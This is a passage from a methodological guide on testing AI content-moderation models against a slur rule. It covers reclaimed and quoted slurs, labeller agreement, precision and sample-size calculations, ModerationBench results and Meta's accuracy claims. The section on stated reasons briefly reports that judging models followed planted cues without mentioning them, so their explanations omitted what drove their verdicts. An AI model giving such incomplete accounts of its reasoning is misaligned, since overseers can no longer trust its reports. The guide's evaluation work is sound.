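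Their pairs can't isolate the cause, because they aren't minimal. The longest string of words shared by a post and its reply averaged only 3.4 words. And because experts wrote the replies to hate speech, a model could have done well by recognising a calm, reasoned argument, without working out whose words it contained. The two versions in the grandfather pair differ by a single word, and neither contains an argument.

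### Reclaimed slurs

Reclaimed use is harder than quotation because the correct label depends on who is speaking. Chance and Chang's test, which also included Perspective, covered the n-word, the f-word (a slur against gay men) and the b-word (a slur against women). No model's overall kappa with the human labels was above 0.30.

Raw accuracy was no better. A system that always answered "reclaimed" would have been right for about 59 percent of the posts. Only GPT-4o and OpenAI's moderation model did better than that, and only after the researchers added definitions to the prompt. All the systems did best on the b-word and worst on the n-word, where nearly every kappa was negative and the highest was 0.04.

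Some of the disagreement comes from the labels. The posts and labels were taken from an earlier study, *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (Chance, Pattichis and colleagues, 2026), in which members of the targeted groups barely agreed with one another about which uses were reclaimed. Two people read a post about a "lemonade moment" in opposite ways because one took the phrase as a reference to Beyoncé and the other saw no meaning in it.

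Low agreement limits how well any model can score. Treating alpha as the average correlation between two labellers, a standard formula estimates how closely the average ratings of two equally large panels would match:

correlation between panels = n × alpha / [1 + (n − 1) × alpha]

Here n is the number of labellers on each panel.

| Slur | Labellers | Alpha | Expected correlation between two panels |
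|---|---|---|---|
| b-word | 9 | 0.21 | 0.71 |
| f-word | 6 | 0.10 | 0.39 |
| n-word | 6 | −0.03 | about 0 |

A second panel's ratings of the n-word posts would probably have had almost no relation to the original panel's, so a model could not reliably match those labels however well it understood the posts. The models also did best on the slur where the labellers agreed most. Chance and Chang are right to worry that moderation systems serve Black users worst, but we can't tell from these labels how much of the poor result is due to the models. The result for WildGuard is clearer, because a system that flagged every reclaimed use would have done badly under almost any labels.

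The two labels also don't match the slur rule. The labellers chose between two kinds of reclaimed use and "neither", and Chance and Chang then counted "neither" as derogatory. But a post that quotes a slur to condemn it is neither reclaimed use nor derogatory. The posts also include a joke about smoking 20 cigarettes at once that uses the British slang word. A model that correctly labelled such a post as not derogatory could still have been marked wrong.

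Four of the systems did not directly classify posts as derogatory or not, so the researchers converted their outputs. They counted as a "derogatory" verdict a harmful-request label from WildGuard, an unsafe label from Llama Guard, a policy-violation probability above 50 percent from ShieldGemma, or a score above 0.7 from Perspective. WildGuard's failure on these posts doesn't show that it fails at its intended job of checking requests to chatbots.

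The labellers also had to assume that the author belonged to the targeted group, but the models' original prompt did not mention the author. A model that called an ambiguous post derogatory may therefore have treated the author as an outsider. The revised prompt, which contained the definitions, included the assumption of group membership. It also changed the model's role from content moderation assistant to expert in sociolinguistics.

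With the revised instructions, F1 for recognising reclaimed use rose by 0.11 to 0.27 for four systems and fell for Llama 3.1 and WildChat, although the paper elsewhere calls ShieldGemma's gain of 0.19 the largest. Chance and Chang conclude that definitions change how models justify their decisions more than how they make them, but gains of this size are hard to dismiss. For the systems that got the full revised prompt, the gains may come from the definitions, the assumption about the author or the new role. Testing each change separately would show which one helped.

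Most of these models date from 2024. In the competition that Ferrando and colleagues describe, the winning system on the English posts used a somewhat newer model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and a database of reclaimed terms. The system's F1 averaged over the two classes was 0.64. Always answering "not reclaimed" would have scored about 0.48, because only 147 of the 1,711 English posts were labelled reclaimed. Agreement between labellers on the English posts was low (alpha of 0.16), so noisy labels probably lowered the system's score too.

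Claude Haiku 4.5 is a small model, and stronger ones may do better. A platform can check by testing the model it plans to use on pairs with settled labels.

### When the post doesn't say who is speaking

Removing the last sentence from "Love you, you mad [slur]. From a fellow [slur]" produces the test set's indeterminate case, because nothing in the remaining text shows which group the writer belongs to.

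The tester can still check whether a model uses this fact when the prompt includes it. The tester runs the same post twice, once with a note that the writer belongs to the targeted group and once with a note that they don't. The model should allow the post with the first note and remove it with the second. If it gives the same verdict both times, more information about users won't help it apply clause 4.

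Chance and colleagues asked people a similar pair of questions. For every post, labellers said whether they would want a moderation system to report it if the author belonged to the group, and whether they would want it reported if the author did not. For the n-word and the f-word, they tended to want fewer reports when the author was a member.

Perspective received only the text, so it gave each post the same score whether the author was a member or an outsider. The researchers compared that score with the share of labellers who wanted the post reported. For the n-word, the average gap was 0.14 for outsiders and 0.42 for members, so Perspective in effect scored everyone who wrote the word as an outsider. For the b-word, the gap was slightly smaller for members (0.18) than for outsiders (0.22).

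Giving a system the writer's profile usually did not help in the competition. Teams could enter the Italian and Spanish tasks with the text alone or with the writers' short biographies as well. Adding the biographies lowered the score in 15 of the 24 comparisons, which included the organisers' own baseline systems, and the largest improvement was about 0.03. One team blamed generic biographies such as "Music lover", which give no information about the writer's group. These systems were mostly small models trained for the task, so a large model might make better use of a biography that does identify the writer's group.

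Profiles also raise a privacy problem. Tedeschini and Fasulo (2026), in *AIWizards at MULTIPRIDE*, built a system that estimates from posts and biographies whether an author belongs to the LGBTQ+ community. They say they do not endorse using it to identify or expose anyone. A platform that made such estimates to protect reclaimed speech would create a record of its users' likely sexuality, which could do more harm than the wrongful removals.

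It is safer to rely on what people have chosen to say in the post or the surrounding conversation. If that isn't enough, the post remains indeterminate until the rule defines how to handle it.

### What a stated reason proves

A correct explanation doesn't show that the model followed the rule. Suppose a model allows the post about the census and explains that "clause 3 applies because the post describes how officials used the word in 1920". The model might have written the same sentence even if its decision had depended only on the date.

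Consistent explanations don't show that a model applies the rule reliably. Chance and Chang ran each model three times and compared its reasons across runs using BERTScore, which measures how similar two texts are in meaning and gives identical texts a score of 1. Every model scored above 0.95, and Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and WildChat gave essentially the same reasons each time. Reasons from different models also scored about 0.91 on average, even though the models often reached different verdicts. BERTScore tends to be high for any texts on the same subject, so the similarity between models is less remarkable than it looks. Still, if similar reasons accompany opposite verdicts, the reasons are weak evidence of how the models reached those verdicts.

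The models repeated the added definitions whichever verdict they gave, which is harder to interpret. The word "reclamatory", which appeared only in the revised prompt, became the most characteristic word in their reasons for calling uses of the n-word derogatory. With the original prompt, the models more often cited details of the post, such as emojis or playful wording.

A careful moderator who applies a definition of reclaimed use and finds that a post doesn't meet it would also write that the post is "not reclamatory". Chance and Chang counted words, and they acknowledge that their method can't detect negation. For example, "positive" scored highly in reasons for derogatory verdicts because the models wrote that positive intent was lacking. The borrowed vocabulary therefore doesn't prove either that the models applied the definitions or that they ignored them.

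Other evidence suggests that a model's stated reasons can omit what influenced its verdict. Chen and colleagues cite a study in which judging models followed planted cues and never mentioned them. Similarly, a username could sway a moderation model's verdict even if its explanation cites only clause 2.

Recognising a mention doesn't guarantee the right verdict either. Gligorić and colleagues compared GPT-4's answers about use and mention with its separate verdicts on whether the same replies were harmful, pooling results for hate speech and misinformation. GPT-4 flagged 4.5 percent of replies as harmful when it had correctly recognised a mention, and 15.8 percent when it had mistaken the mention for use. The distinction clearly mattered, but GPT-4 usually reached the right verdict even when it got the distinction wrong.

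Testers can use pairs to check a model's stated reason for a verdict. Suppose the stated reason for allowing the post is that the census used the word. The tester can replace "The 1920 census listed" with "I'd list". If the model still allows the post, its verdict didn't depend on the census. The tester can then restore the census and change a detail that wasn't part of the stated reason, such as the street name. If the verdict changes, the stated reason was incomplete.

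The edit must change which verdict is correct. For example, if a post both reports an insult and discusses the word's history, clause 3 still allows it after the tester removes the report, so the verdict should stay the same. Even when every edit has the expected effect, the test shows only that the verdict depends on the feature named in the model's explanation, not that the explanation describes how the model reached the verdict.

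A model's stated reasons are more useful for finding faults than for proving that it works. Suppose a model wrongly removes "He told me go back where you came from, [slur]". If its stated reason is that the writer is telling someone to leave, it has attributed the quoted words to the wrong speaker, and worked examples might help. If its stated reason is that the slur is unacceptable even in a report, it has recognized the post as a report but overridden clause 2, and the prompt may need to state more firmly that the exceptions apply.

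A correct verdict with a bad reason is also worth following up. If the model's stated reason for allowing the census post is that it "doesn't name anyone", the tester can write a version that names a family, such as "The 1920 census listed the Harrisons as [slur]s". The rule still allows this version, but a model that relies on its stated reason will remove it.

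## Testing on real posts and against human moderators

Suppose the test set has 80 forbidden posts and 120 allowed ones, and a model removes 90 percent of the forbidden posts and 2 percent of the allowed ones. It removes 72 posts correctly and two or three wrongly. On a live platform, the same two rates could produce almost as many wrong removals as right ones, because a much larger share of posts there are allowed.

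| | Test set | 100,000 posts, 2.7% forbidden | 100,000 posts, 0.29% forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden posts | 80 | 2,700 | 290 |
| Right removals | 72 | 2,430 | 261 |
| Wrong removals | 2.4 | 1,946 | 1,994 |
| Share of removals that are right | 97% | 56% | 12% |

*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) found that 2.7 percent of randomly chosen posts on the social network Bluesky needed a moderation label. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026) estimated that 0.29 percent of tweets were hateful, averaged over eight languages.

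Researchers call the last row of the table precision. The share of forbidden posts that a system catches is its recall, which is 1 minus the missed violation rate. If v is the share of posts that are forbidden and w is the false removal rate, then:

precision = v × recall / [v × recall + (1 − v) × w]

With 2.7 percent of posts forbidden and a recall of 90 percent, a platform that wants nine in ten removals to be right can wrongly remove only about 0.28 percent of allowed posts. The test set is too small to confirm a rate that low. Even if the model made no mistakes on the 120 allowed posts, its false removal rate could plausibly be as high as 2.5 percent. Ruling out a rate above 0.28 percent would take about 1,080 allowed posts without an error.

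The error rates will also change outside the test set. All 120 allowed posts contain [slur], while most posts on a platform are about everyday topics and a model should almost never remove them. The test set therefore probably overstates the false removal rate across all posts. It could just as easily understate the rate for posts that contain the word, because real posts depend on earlier messages and private jokes that invented posts leave out.

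### Sampling real posts

To measure a model's errors in use, the tester needs a sample of real posts collected before moderators have removed any. Tonneau and colleagues used a collection of every public tweet from one day in September 2022, captured about ten minutes after posting. A sample collected months later would miss the posts that moderators had taken down, including those removed wrongly.

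When violations are rare, a random sample must be very large to include enough of them. Tonneau and colleagues drew 30,000 random tweets per language, which at a rate of 0.29 percent would include only about 87 hateful ones. Historical discussions of a slur are rarer still. The usual solution is to sort posts into rough groups, sample each group separately, and weight the results by group size.

Suppose 100,000 posts in a month contain [slur]. A keyword filter, using terms such as "museum" or "1920s", or a cheap model quickly sorts them into four groups. The panel labels 100 posts from each group.

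| Rough group | Posts in the month | Posts each sampled post represents | Model's error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probably abuse | 60,000 | 600 | 4% |
| Probably quotation | 25,000 | 250 | 10% |
| Probably reclaimed | 14,000 | 140 | 20% |
| Probably history | 1,000 | 10 | 30% |

The plain average of the four error rates is 16 percent, but this gives the 1,000 history posts the same weight as the 60,000 abusive ones. Weighting each rate by its group's share of posts gives 0.60 × 4 + 0.25 × 10 + 0.14 × 20 + 0.01 × 30 = 8 percent, which is the error rate users would experience.

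A random sample of 400 posts would estimate that overall rate slightly more precisely, with a standard error of 1.4 points instead of 1.5. But it would contain about four history posts, too few to show that the model gets 30 percent of them wrong.

The rough sort will put some posts in the wrong group, and the weights can magnify those errors. Suppose 90 of the 100 "probably history" posts really are about history and the model removes 27 of them. Multiplied by ten, that is 270 wrong removals out of 900, or 30 percent. Now suppose the model also removed one post in the "probably abuse" sample that turns out to be about history. That post counts as 600, so the estimate rises to 870 out of 1,500, or 58 percent. When one post can change the estimate this much, the panel should label more posts from the "probably abuse" group before anyone relies on the figure.

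The tester also needs some posts from outside the word list, since people disguise slurs with altered spellings. Majumdar and colleagues looked for missed violations by searching 40 million posts for those most similar to posts Bluesky had already labelled. This finds many violations quickly, but the similar posts are not a random sample, so the tester cannot extrapolate the error rate on them to the whole platform.

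A platform may care more about how many people see mistakes than about how many posts they affect. To account for this, Tonneau and colleagues drew a separate sample of 15,000 tweets per language in which a tweet's chance of selection was proportional to its early likes, replies and shares. Error rates in this sample reflect what readers see, while those in the random sample reflect what happens to the people who post.

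### ModerationBench

In September 2026, Majumdar and colleagues released ModerationBench, a set of 4,000 Bluesky posts with text and images. Unusually, it lets researchers compare language models with the moderation system a platform was using. Two of the researchers labelled every post as safe or unsafe under Bluesky's definitions, and a third settled the remaining disagreements.

| Group of 1,000 posts | How the researchers chose them | Unsafe, according to the labellers |
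|---|---|---|
| Random | At random from March to December 2025 | 2.7% |
| Moderated | Posts that Bluesky had labelled, balanced across nine labels | 83.7% |
| Near-moderated | Unlabelled posts most similar to the moderated ones | 34.6% |
| Safe | Posts by verified organisations, such as news outlets and universities | 0% |

A post is "unsafe" if it needs one of Bluesky's labels. Several of these cover sexual images, and others cover rudeness, intolerance and threats, so the results are not specifically about slurs. The researchers balanced the sample across all nine labels, but a few labels account for most of Bluesky's decisions, so the 83.7 percent is not Bluesky's precision in practice.

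Kappa between the two labellers was 0.81, which is high for this kind of work, but much of that agreement is due to the mix of post groups. The labellers disagreed on 31 of the random posts, and only about 27 posts in that group were labelled unsafe in the end. If each labeller had flagged 27, kappa for the random posts alone would be about 0.41. The same calculation over all 4,000 posts gives 0.81, matching the published figure.

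The next table compares four models, each given the full policy in the prompt, with Bluesky's own system. F1 combines precision and recall into one score, with the labellers' verdicts taken as correct.

| System | Random: precision | Random: recall | Random: F1 | Moderated: F1 | Near-moderated: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| Gemma 4 | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.92 | 0.81 |
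| Qwen3.5 | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| GPT-5.6 | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| Bluesky's system | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.91 | 0 |

On random posts, all four models caught several times as many violations as Bluesky's system, and none flagged a safe post. The recall figures for random posts are all multiples of 1/24, which suggests they were calculated from about 24 unsafe posts. Gemini 3.5 would then have caught 16 of them, with a 95 percent interval for recall of 47 to 82 percent, and Bluesky's system three, with an interval of 4 to 31 percent. The gap between the models and Bluesky's system is therefore real, but the differences in recall between the models could easily be due to chance.

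Bluesky's system is also a weak baseline. Its automated part examines images, and human moderators assign the labels for rudeness, intolerance and threats, so a rude post without an image gets no label unless a moderator looks at it. The comparison shows that the models find posts Bluesky overlooks, but it doesn't show that they judge posts better than its moderators do. Bluesky's zero on the near-moderated posts results from how the researchers chose that group.

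Flagging every post in the moderated group gives an F1 of 0.91, so the models' high scores there don't show that they can tell violations from allowed posts. Precision and recall together show how the models handled the allowed posts. Gemini 3.5 wrongly flagged about 1 percent of the allowed posts in the random group, 11 percent in the near-moderated group and about two thirds in the moderated group. A single false removal rate across the groups would hide how badly it did on allowed posts that resemble violations, such as those that quote a slur to condemn it.

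### What the policy text changed

Majumdar and colleagues tested four versions of the policy. The shortest, at 242 words, had only the label definitions. The others added the platform's reasons for its rules (1,574 words), detailed rules on what each label covers (1,198 words), or both. Models with only the definitions flagged far more posts than the labellers did. Detailed rules roughly halved the number of posts flagged and improved F1 on the random posts by up to 25 percent.

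This supports writing out the exceptions in a rule, but the detailed rules were partly the researchers' own. Bluesky does not publish its instructions to moderators, so the researchers used a Claude model to help reconstruct them from public documents, including those of the company that supplies Bluesky's image classifier.

The best model did about as well with past decisions as with detailed rules. With ten typical examples of each label, Gemini 3.5 had an F1 of 0.59 on random posts, but it cost 2.7 times as much to run. The models did worse when the examples were chosen for their similarity to the post under review, because they flagged too many posts. Llama Guard 4, which Meta trained specifically to detect unsafe content, scored 0.14 with its own rules and 0.24 with Bluesky's. The general model it is based on scored 0.44.

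### Which rules the models cited

The models mostly agreed with one another. Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 agreed least on the moderated posts, where their Gwet's AC1 was 0.78. AC1 corrects for chance agreement and depends less than kappa on how common each label is. Changing the amount of policy text left 95 to 96 percent of a model's verdicts unchanged.

The researchers also asked the models to name the parts of the policy that supported their verdicts on the moderated posts. About 40 percent of the policy's 177 rules appeared in neither Gemma's nor Qwen's answers. The two models were more similar in how often they cited each rule when they chose the same label (a rank correlation of 0.82) than when they chose different labels (0.58).

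Some of that drop is unavoidable, since a model that labels a post rude will cite the rule on rudeness. But on posts that Gemma labelled rude and Qwen labelled safe, Gemma more often cited the definition of rudeness and Qwen more often cited the exceptions. This matters for other rules with exceptions. The slur rule could produce the same split if one model stops at clause 1 and another goes on to clauses 2 to 4. As with any stated reason, the citations don't prove that the rules caused the verdicts.

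Two of the researchers could not reliably tell which model was right when Gemma and Qwen disagreed. Their kappa on which decision was better was 0.27, and on posts that one model labeled rude and the other safe, they preferred the same decision only 40 percent of the time. Many of these posts may be indeterminate.

Majumdar and colleagues ran the models at temperature zero and did not measure how often the same request gives a different verdict. ModerationBench therefore provides evidence of validity but not of stability between runs. Each post was also judged without its replies or links, and none of the labellers was a professional moderator.

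### How well people agree

An F1 of 0.60 or a kappa of 0.50 is hard to judge without knowing how people do on the same task. In the study by Tonneau and colleagues, three trained native speakers labelled each of 540,000 tweets as hateful, offensive or neutral under Twitter's policy. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.50 overall and ranged from 0.36 for Spanish to 0.65 for Turkish. Some of this disagreement was over whether a tweet was offensive or neutral, which made no difference under a policy that banned only hate.

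The classifiers they tested had trouble with the same boundary. No cut-off gave any of them both high precision and high recall, and GPT-5.1 achieved high recall only with very low precision. Most of the false alarms were tweets that were offensive but not hateful, but the classifiers also flagged tweets that quoted or mentioned hate.

People don't always agree with themselves either. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) had 16 people label the same texts twice, two weeks apart. When labelling offensive language, people gave the same answer both times in 74.4 percent of cases. The researchers chose 50 texts because earlier labellers had disagreed about them, so the figure would probably be higher for ordinary posts.

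*Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability* (Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran, 2023) reports a similar experiment with texts that were not selected for disagreement. Twenty-two bilingual people judged 96 texts as hateful or not, then judged them again at least two weeks later, with half of the texts switched between English and German. People gave the same answer both times in 74.5 percent of cases, with a kappa of 0.49. Agreement between different people was lower (0.28). The group's majority verdict was steadier, with a kappa of 0.77 between rounds, which is a good reason to take reference labels from a panel.

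*Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, October 2026) points the same way but is weak evidence for moderation. It compared how consistently an expert and three models each relabelled passages in three Sumerian myths. The expert's kappa was 0.17 to 0.29, against 0.50 to 0.85 for the models. There was only one expert, who chose from seven abstract categories and waited between five weeks and ten months before relabelling a myth, while the models' runs followed one another almost immediately.

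Models tested on offensive tweets have agreed with their own earlier labels at a median kappa of 0.91, compared with 0.49 for people. The intervals between labeling rounds differ here as well, so a fair comparison would rerun the model after two weeks. A person who changes their mind may also have learned something about the word in the meantime.

### The alternative annotator test

Whether a model looks better or worse than human labellers depends on what each is compared with. If the model and every labeller are right on 90 percent of posts and their errors are independent, two labellers will agree on 82 percent of posts. The model will match the majority of three labellers on 88 percent, while each of those three will match that majority on 91 percent, because their own vote counts towards it. The model is exactly as accurate as the labellers, but its 88 percent would look better than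 people when compared with the 82 percent and worse when compared with the 91 percent.

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, avoid this by comparing the model and each person with the same group of other people. The test works as follows:

1. At least three people label the same random sample of 50 to 100 items, and the model labels it too.
2. The tester sets one person aside. For each item, the tester works out what share of the remaining people chose the same label as the model, and what share chose the same label as the person set aside.
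3. Whichever has the higher share wins the item. If the shares are equal, both get credit.
4. The tester calculates the share of items for which the model gets credit and the share for which the person does. A one-sided t-test then checks whether the model's share is higher than the person's share minus an allowance, called epsilon.
5. The tester repeats steps 2 to 4 for every person and corrects the results for having run several tests.
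6. The model passes if it beats at least half of the people in this sense.

The allowance is made because a model is cheaper than a person. Calderon and colleagues use 0.2 when comparing the model with experts, 0.15 with skilled labellers and 0.1 with crowdworkers.

Suppose five experts label 100 posts and the tester sets aside one of them, Ana. The model and Ana give the same verdict on 88 posts, so both get credit for those. On the other 12, most of the remaining four experts side with the model five times and with Ana seven times. The model therefore gets credit for 93 percent of the posts and Ana for 95 percent. The model trails by 2 points, far less than the 20 the test allows, so it counts as beating Ana.

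The allowance is large enough that a clearly worse model can pass. If the other labellers had sided with the model on 6 posts and with Ana on 16, the gap would be 10 points, and the model would still win. If the same happened with all five labellers, the model would pass the whole test.

Rare violations cause a bigger problem. Suppose the 100 posts are a random sample from a platform, three of them are forbidden, and all five labellers agree on every post. A model that allows everything would trail each labeller by only 3 points and pass, even with an allowance of 0.1. Calderon and colleagues offer a modified version of the test for uneven labels, and a platform should either use it or run the original test on a sample with enough allowed and forbidden posts.

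*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), a successor published in November, uses Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement. The test repeatedly resamples the items, draws three human labels for each, replaces one with the model's label, and measures how much alpha falls. By default, the model passes if the test shows, at the 5 percent significance level, that disagreement rises by less than a tenth. If people have an alpha of 0.50, for example, the mixed panel's alpha may be as low as 0.45. In the example with three forbidden posts, alpha would fall from 1 to about 0.49, and the model that allows everything would fail.

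The newer test also works when different people labelled different posts, as is common on large projects. About 100 items are often enough. Omar and colleagues applied it to 18 models and 20 datasets, and the models passed in 71 of 201 combinations. The figure rose to 95 when they picked the best of several prompting methods for each model, though choosing the best result afterwards makes models look better than they are.

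Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only where human agreement is at least 0.2, since otherwise there is little shared judgement for a model to preserve. In the study by Chance and colleagues, two of the three sets of labels for reclaimed slurs fall below that threshold, with alphas of 0.10 and −0.03. Omar and colleagues also warn that a model can pass while disagreeing with a smaller group of labellers. For the slur rule, that group could be members of the community the slur targets, so the tester should compare the model with their verdicts separately.

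### Comparing a model with working moderators

Both tests measure whether a model could replace one person on a panel. A platform usually wants to know whether the model could replace moderators who work quickly. Tonneau and colleagues assumed in their cost estimates that a moderator reviews 100 tweets an hour, or one every 36 seconds, and they thought moderators normally work faster than that.

The most direct comparison gives the same real posts to the model and to moderators under their normal working conditions. A separate panel then settles the reference labels without seeing either set of verdicts. Suppose the result for 1,000 posts is:

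| | Moderators right | Moderators wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model right | 900 | 35 |
| Model wrong | 25 | 40 |

The moderators made 75 mistakes and the model made 65, which is 13 percent fewer. But the whole difference comes from the 60 posts that only one of them got right. The model got 35 of these right and the moderators got 25, a split that could easily be chance. The 95 percent interval for the difference runs from 5 more mistakes by the model to 25 fewer. With 10,000 posts and the same proportions, the model's advantage would be clear.

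### Meta's 13 percent

According to Dupré, Meta told the Guardian in November 2026 that its newer AI systems find 10 percent more real violations than people do. Meta also said they make 13 percent fewer mistakes on average "when enforcing against violating content". The Decoder reports that the figures come from tests since March.

Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* describes the testing in general terms. Before a system makes real decisions, Meta compares the system's verdicts with those of its most experienced reviewers. This is sensible, and experienced reviewers are a better standard than past moderation decisions. But if their verdicts were also the reference labels for the 13 percent, any misreading of the slur rule that these reviewers share would count as correct.

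The statement to the Guardian leaves out how many posts the tests covered, how Meta chose them and who decided what counted as a mistake. It also gives no error rates, so the 13 percent drop could be from 10 percent to 8.7 percent or from 1 percent to 0.87 percent. "Mistakes when enforcing" probably means wrong removals, but the 13 percent could refer to their number or to their share of all removals. These change by different amounts when a system also removes more posts. If reviewers correctly removed 1,000 posts and wrongly removed 100, a system with 10 percent more right removals and 13 percent fewer wrong ones would remove 1,100 correctly and 87 wrongly. The share of removals that were wrong would then fall by about 19 percent.

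The lack of a breakdown by rule and language matters most for slurs. Suppose human reviewers make 1,000 mistakes, ten of them on posts that discuss or reclaim a slur. An AI system could make 30 mistakes on such posts and 840 elsewhere, for a total of 870. It would then make 13 percent fewer mistakes than the reviewers overall, but three times as many on those posts.

Meta's earlier figures suggest that results vary between rules. MediaPost's *Meta To Rely More Heavily On AI For Content Moderation* reports that in early tests on adult sexual solicitation, the AI caught twice as many violations as review teams and made over 60 percent fewer mistakes. If the later average includes that category and measures mistakes in the same way, the other categories must have improved by less than 13 percent on average, and some may have got worse.

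Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* introduced data on "global enforcement precision" to measure the company's progress in making fewer mistakes. Precision in the usual sense covers only the posts a platform acted on, so it doesn't measure missed violations. To show how its systems treat posts like the history lesson, Meta would have to publish false removal rates for posts that contain slurs, broken down by language, along with its human reviewers' rates on the same posts.

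## Deciding whether to rely on the model, and checking it later

A platform that sees a model's results before choosing a pass mark can nearly always find one that the model meets. If the model wrongly removes a quarter of the reclaimed posts, someone can point out that few users write such posts, or that moderators also get them wrong. Both points may be fair, but they are better raised before the test. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends fixing acceptable thresholds in advance and checking the model against human labels on a representative sample. It also advises against letting a model make the final decision when the stakes are high.

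For the slur rule, the platform should write down the highest error rate for each kind of post, the highest flip rate and the lowest pair score it will accept. It should also settle details that people argue about afterwards, such as which prompt counts, whether an unusable reply is a wrong verdict, and what happens if the model meets only some of the limits.

### Choosing the limits

An error rate is easier to judge when converted into a number of wrong decisions. If users write 14,000 reclaimed posts in a month, a 5 percent error rate means 700 wrong removals. Comparing the model's error rate with that of the platform's own moderators on the same posts also helps.

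One limit on the total cost of errors is not enough. Hu compares moderation models with this formula:

cost per post = (1 − v) × false removal rate + v × λ × missed violation rate

Here v is the share of posts that are forbidden, and λ is the number of false removals that would do as much harm as one missed violation. OLMo 2 7B wrongly flagged about 10 percent of harmless items and missed 54 percent of harmful ones. Qwen2.5 32B wrongly flagged 19 percent and missed 9 percent. If 1 percent of posts are forbidden and each missed violation is as bad as ten false removals, OLMo does less total harm by this formula (0.15 against 0.19), because harmless posts are so common. Few platforms would knowingly choose a model that misses half of the abuse, and separate limits on the two error rates prevent that choice.

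### How many posts a limit needs

Suppose the limit is 5 percent and the tester wants 95 percent confidence that the model is below it. The test must then be hard enough that a model with an error rate of exactly 5 percent would pass less than 5 percent of the time. With no errors allowed, this takes 59 posts, because 0.95^59 is just under 0.05. With one error allowed, the tester adds the chance of exactly one error in n posts:

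0.95^n + n × 0.05 × 0.95^(n − 1) ≤ 0.05

The smallest n that works is 93. The last two columns below show how often a model that deserves to pass would do so.

| Errors allowed | Posts needed | Model with a 1% error rate passes | Model with a 2% error rate passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 55% | 30% |
| 1 | 93 | 76% | 44% |
| 2 | 124 | 87% | 55% |
| 5 | 208 | 98% | 76% |

The test set has 40 posts of each kind, and judging all 40 correctly supports only an upper limit of about 7 percent on the error rate. The smallest sufficient test, with 59 posts, would reject nearly half of the models that misjudge just 1 percent of posts. A larger test can reject fewer of these accurate models without passing more of the inaccurate ones.

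The tester has to choose a row of the table before testing starts. If they instead start with 59 posts, add 34 after finding an error, and add another 31 after finding a second, a model with a 5 percent error rate would pass about 9 percent of the time, even though each stage uses a correct number from the table.

When human labels are expensive, a second model can check many verdicts, and people can label a small sample to measure how often the second model is wrong. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses this design to test whether a failure rate exceeds a preset limit. Suppose the second model marks 8 percent of all verdicts as wrong, and in the human-labelled sample it marks 90 percent of real errors and 3 percent of correct verdicts as wrong. The estimated error rate is (0.08 − 0.03) / (0.90 − 0.03), or 5.7 percent. If the second model actually marks 5 percent of correct verdicts as wrong, the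 estimate falls to 3.5 percent, so the small human sample still limits how much the platform can conclude. The method adjusts the pass mark to account for the uncertainty in both rates.

### A completed example

The platform expands the test set to 620 posts with settled labels, 124 of each kind. It sets an error limit of 5 percent for most kinds and 10 percent for disguised abuse, which its moderators also find difficult. With 124 posts of each kind, these limits allow two errors for most kinds and six for disguised abuse. The model judges every post ten times. Only the first verdict counts towards the error limit, because a user's post will get only one. All ten count towards the flip rate, which may average at most 2 percent for each kind.

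The results below are invented.

| Kind of post | Error | Wrong, of 124 | Highest plausible error rate | Limit | Average flip rate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abuse | Missed violation | 1 | 3.8% | 5% | 0.4% | Pass |
| Disguised abuse | Missed violation | 5 | 8.3% | 10% | 1.5% | Pass |
| Condemning quotation | False removal | 2 | just under 5% | 5% | 1.1% | Pass |
| Historical discussion | False removal | 0 | 2.4% | 5% | 0.2% | Pass |
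| Reclaimed use | False removal | 31 | 32% | 5% | 9% | Fail |

The platform also requires a pair score above 90 percent for each of the four kinds of paired cases. With 61 pairs of each kind, this allows two wrong pairs per kind. The model meets this requirement for three kinds, but gets 23 pairs wrong in the fourth, where only the writer's own group changes. In 20 of those 23 pairs, it removes both messages.

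The platform can't rely on this model for the whole rule, even though the model is right on 94 percent of the 620 posts and would have passed a single accuracy threshold of 90 percent. It removed 22 of the 31 wrongly judged reclaimed posts in all ten runs, so a majority vote would not correct those 22 errors.

### After a partial pass

If the model passed on only some kinds of post, the platform could give it a narrower task. The platform has to define that task by something it can observe, such as the model's verdict, because users' posts don't arrive sorted by kind and the model can't sort them reliably. For example, it removes friendly greetings because it mistakes them for abuse. The platform could let the model's "allow" verdicts stand and have people check every removal.

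Having people check every removal would be expensive. In a month with 60,000 abusive posts, 25,000 condemning quotations, 14,000 reclaimed uses and 1,000 historical discussions, the model would remove about 63,400 posts at the invented error rates, 3,900 of them wrongly. Checking them all at 100 posts an hour would take 634 hours. A cheaper option is to add a second prompt that asks the model to look for signs of friendship or shared identity, and to send people only the removals where it finds some. The second prompt should be tested on the 31 wrong removals to see how many it catches, because the model may misread the same posts under both prompts.

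Rewriting the rule may help if the model and the panel fill a gap in it differently. The platform could add to clause 4: "Treat a friendly writer as a member of the group unless the post suggests otherwise." This would settle "Love you, you mad [slur]" and probably reduce false removals, but it would also protect some outsiders. The wording is not the problem, though, if the model removes posts whose writers clearly say they belong to the group.

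Approving the model separately for each kind of post makes a wrong approval more likely. If its true error rate were right at the limit for all five kinds, and each test had a 5 percent chance of wrongly approving it, the chance of at least one wrong approval could reach 1 − 0.95^5, or 23 percent. Requiring the model to pass on every kind avoids this but rejects more good models. After any change, the platform needs new posts for the next test, because it chose the change after seeing the results on the old ones.

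### Choosing which posts people review

Platforms often have people review the posts on which the model seems least certain. This works only if the model is less certain when it is wrong. Hu tested six small open models on about 1,400 items, roughly half of them harmful, and measured the error rate on the items left to the models.

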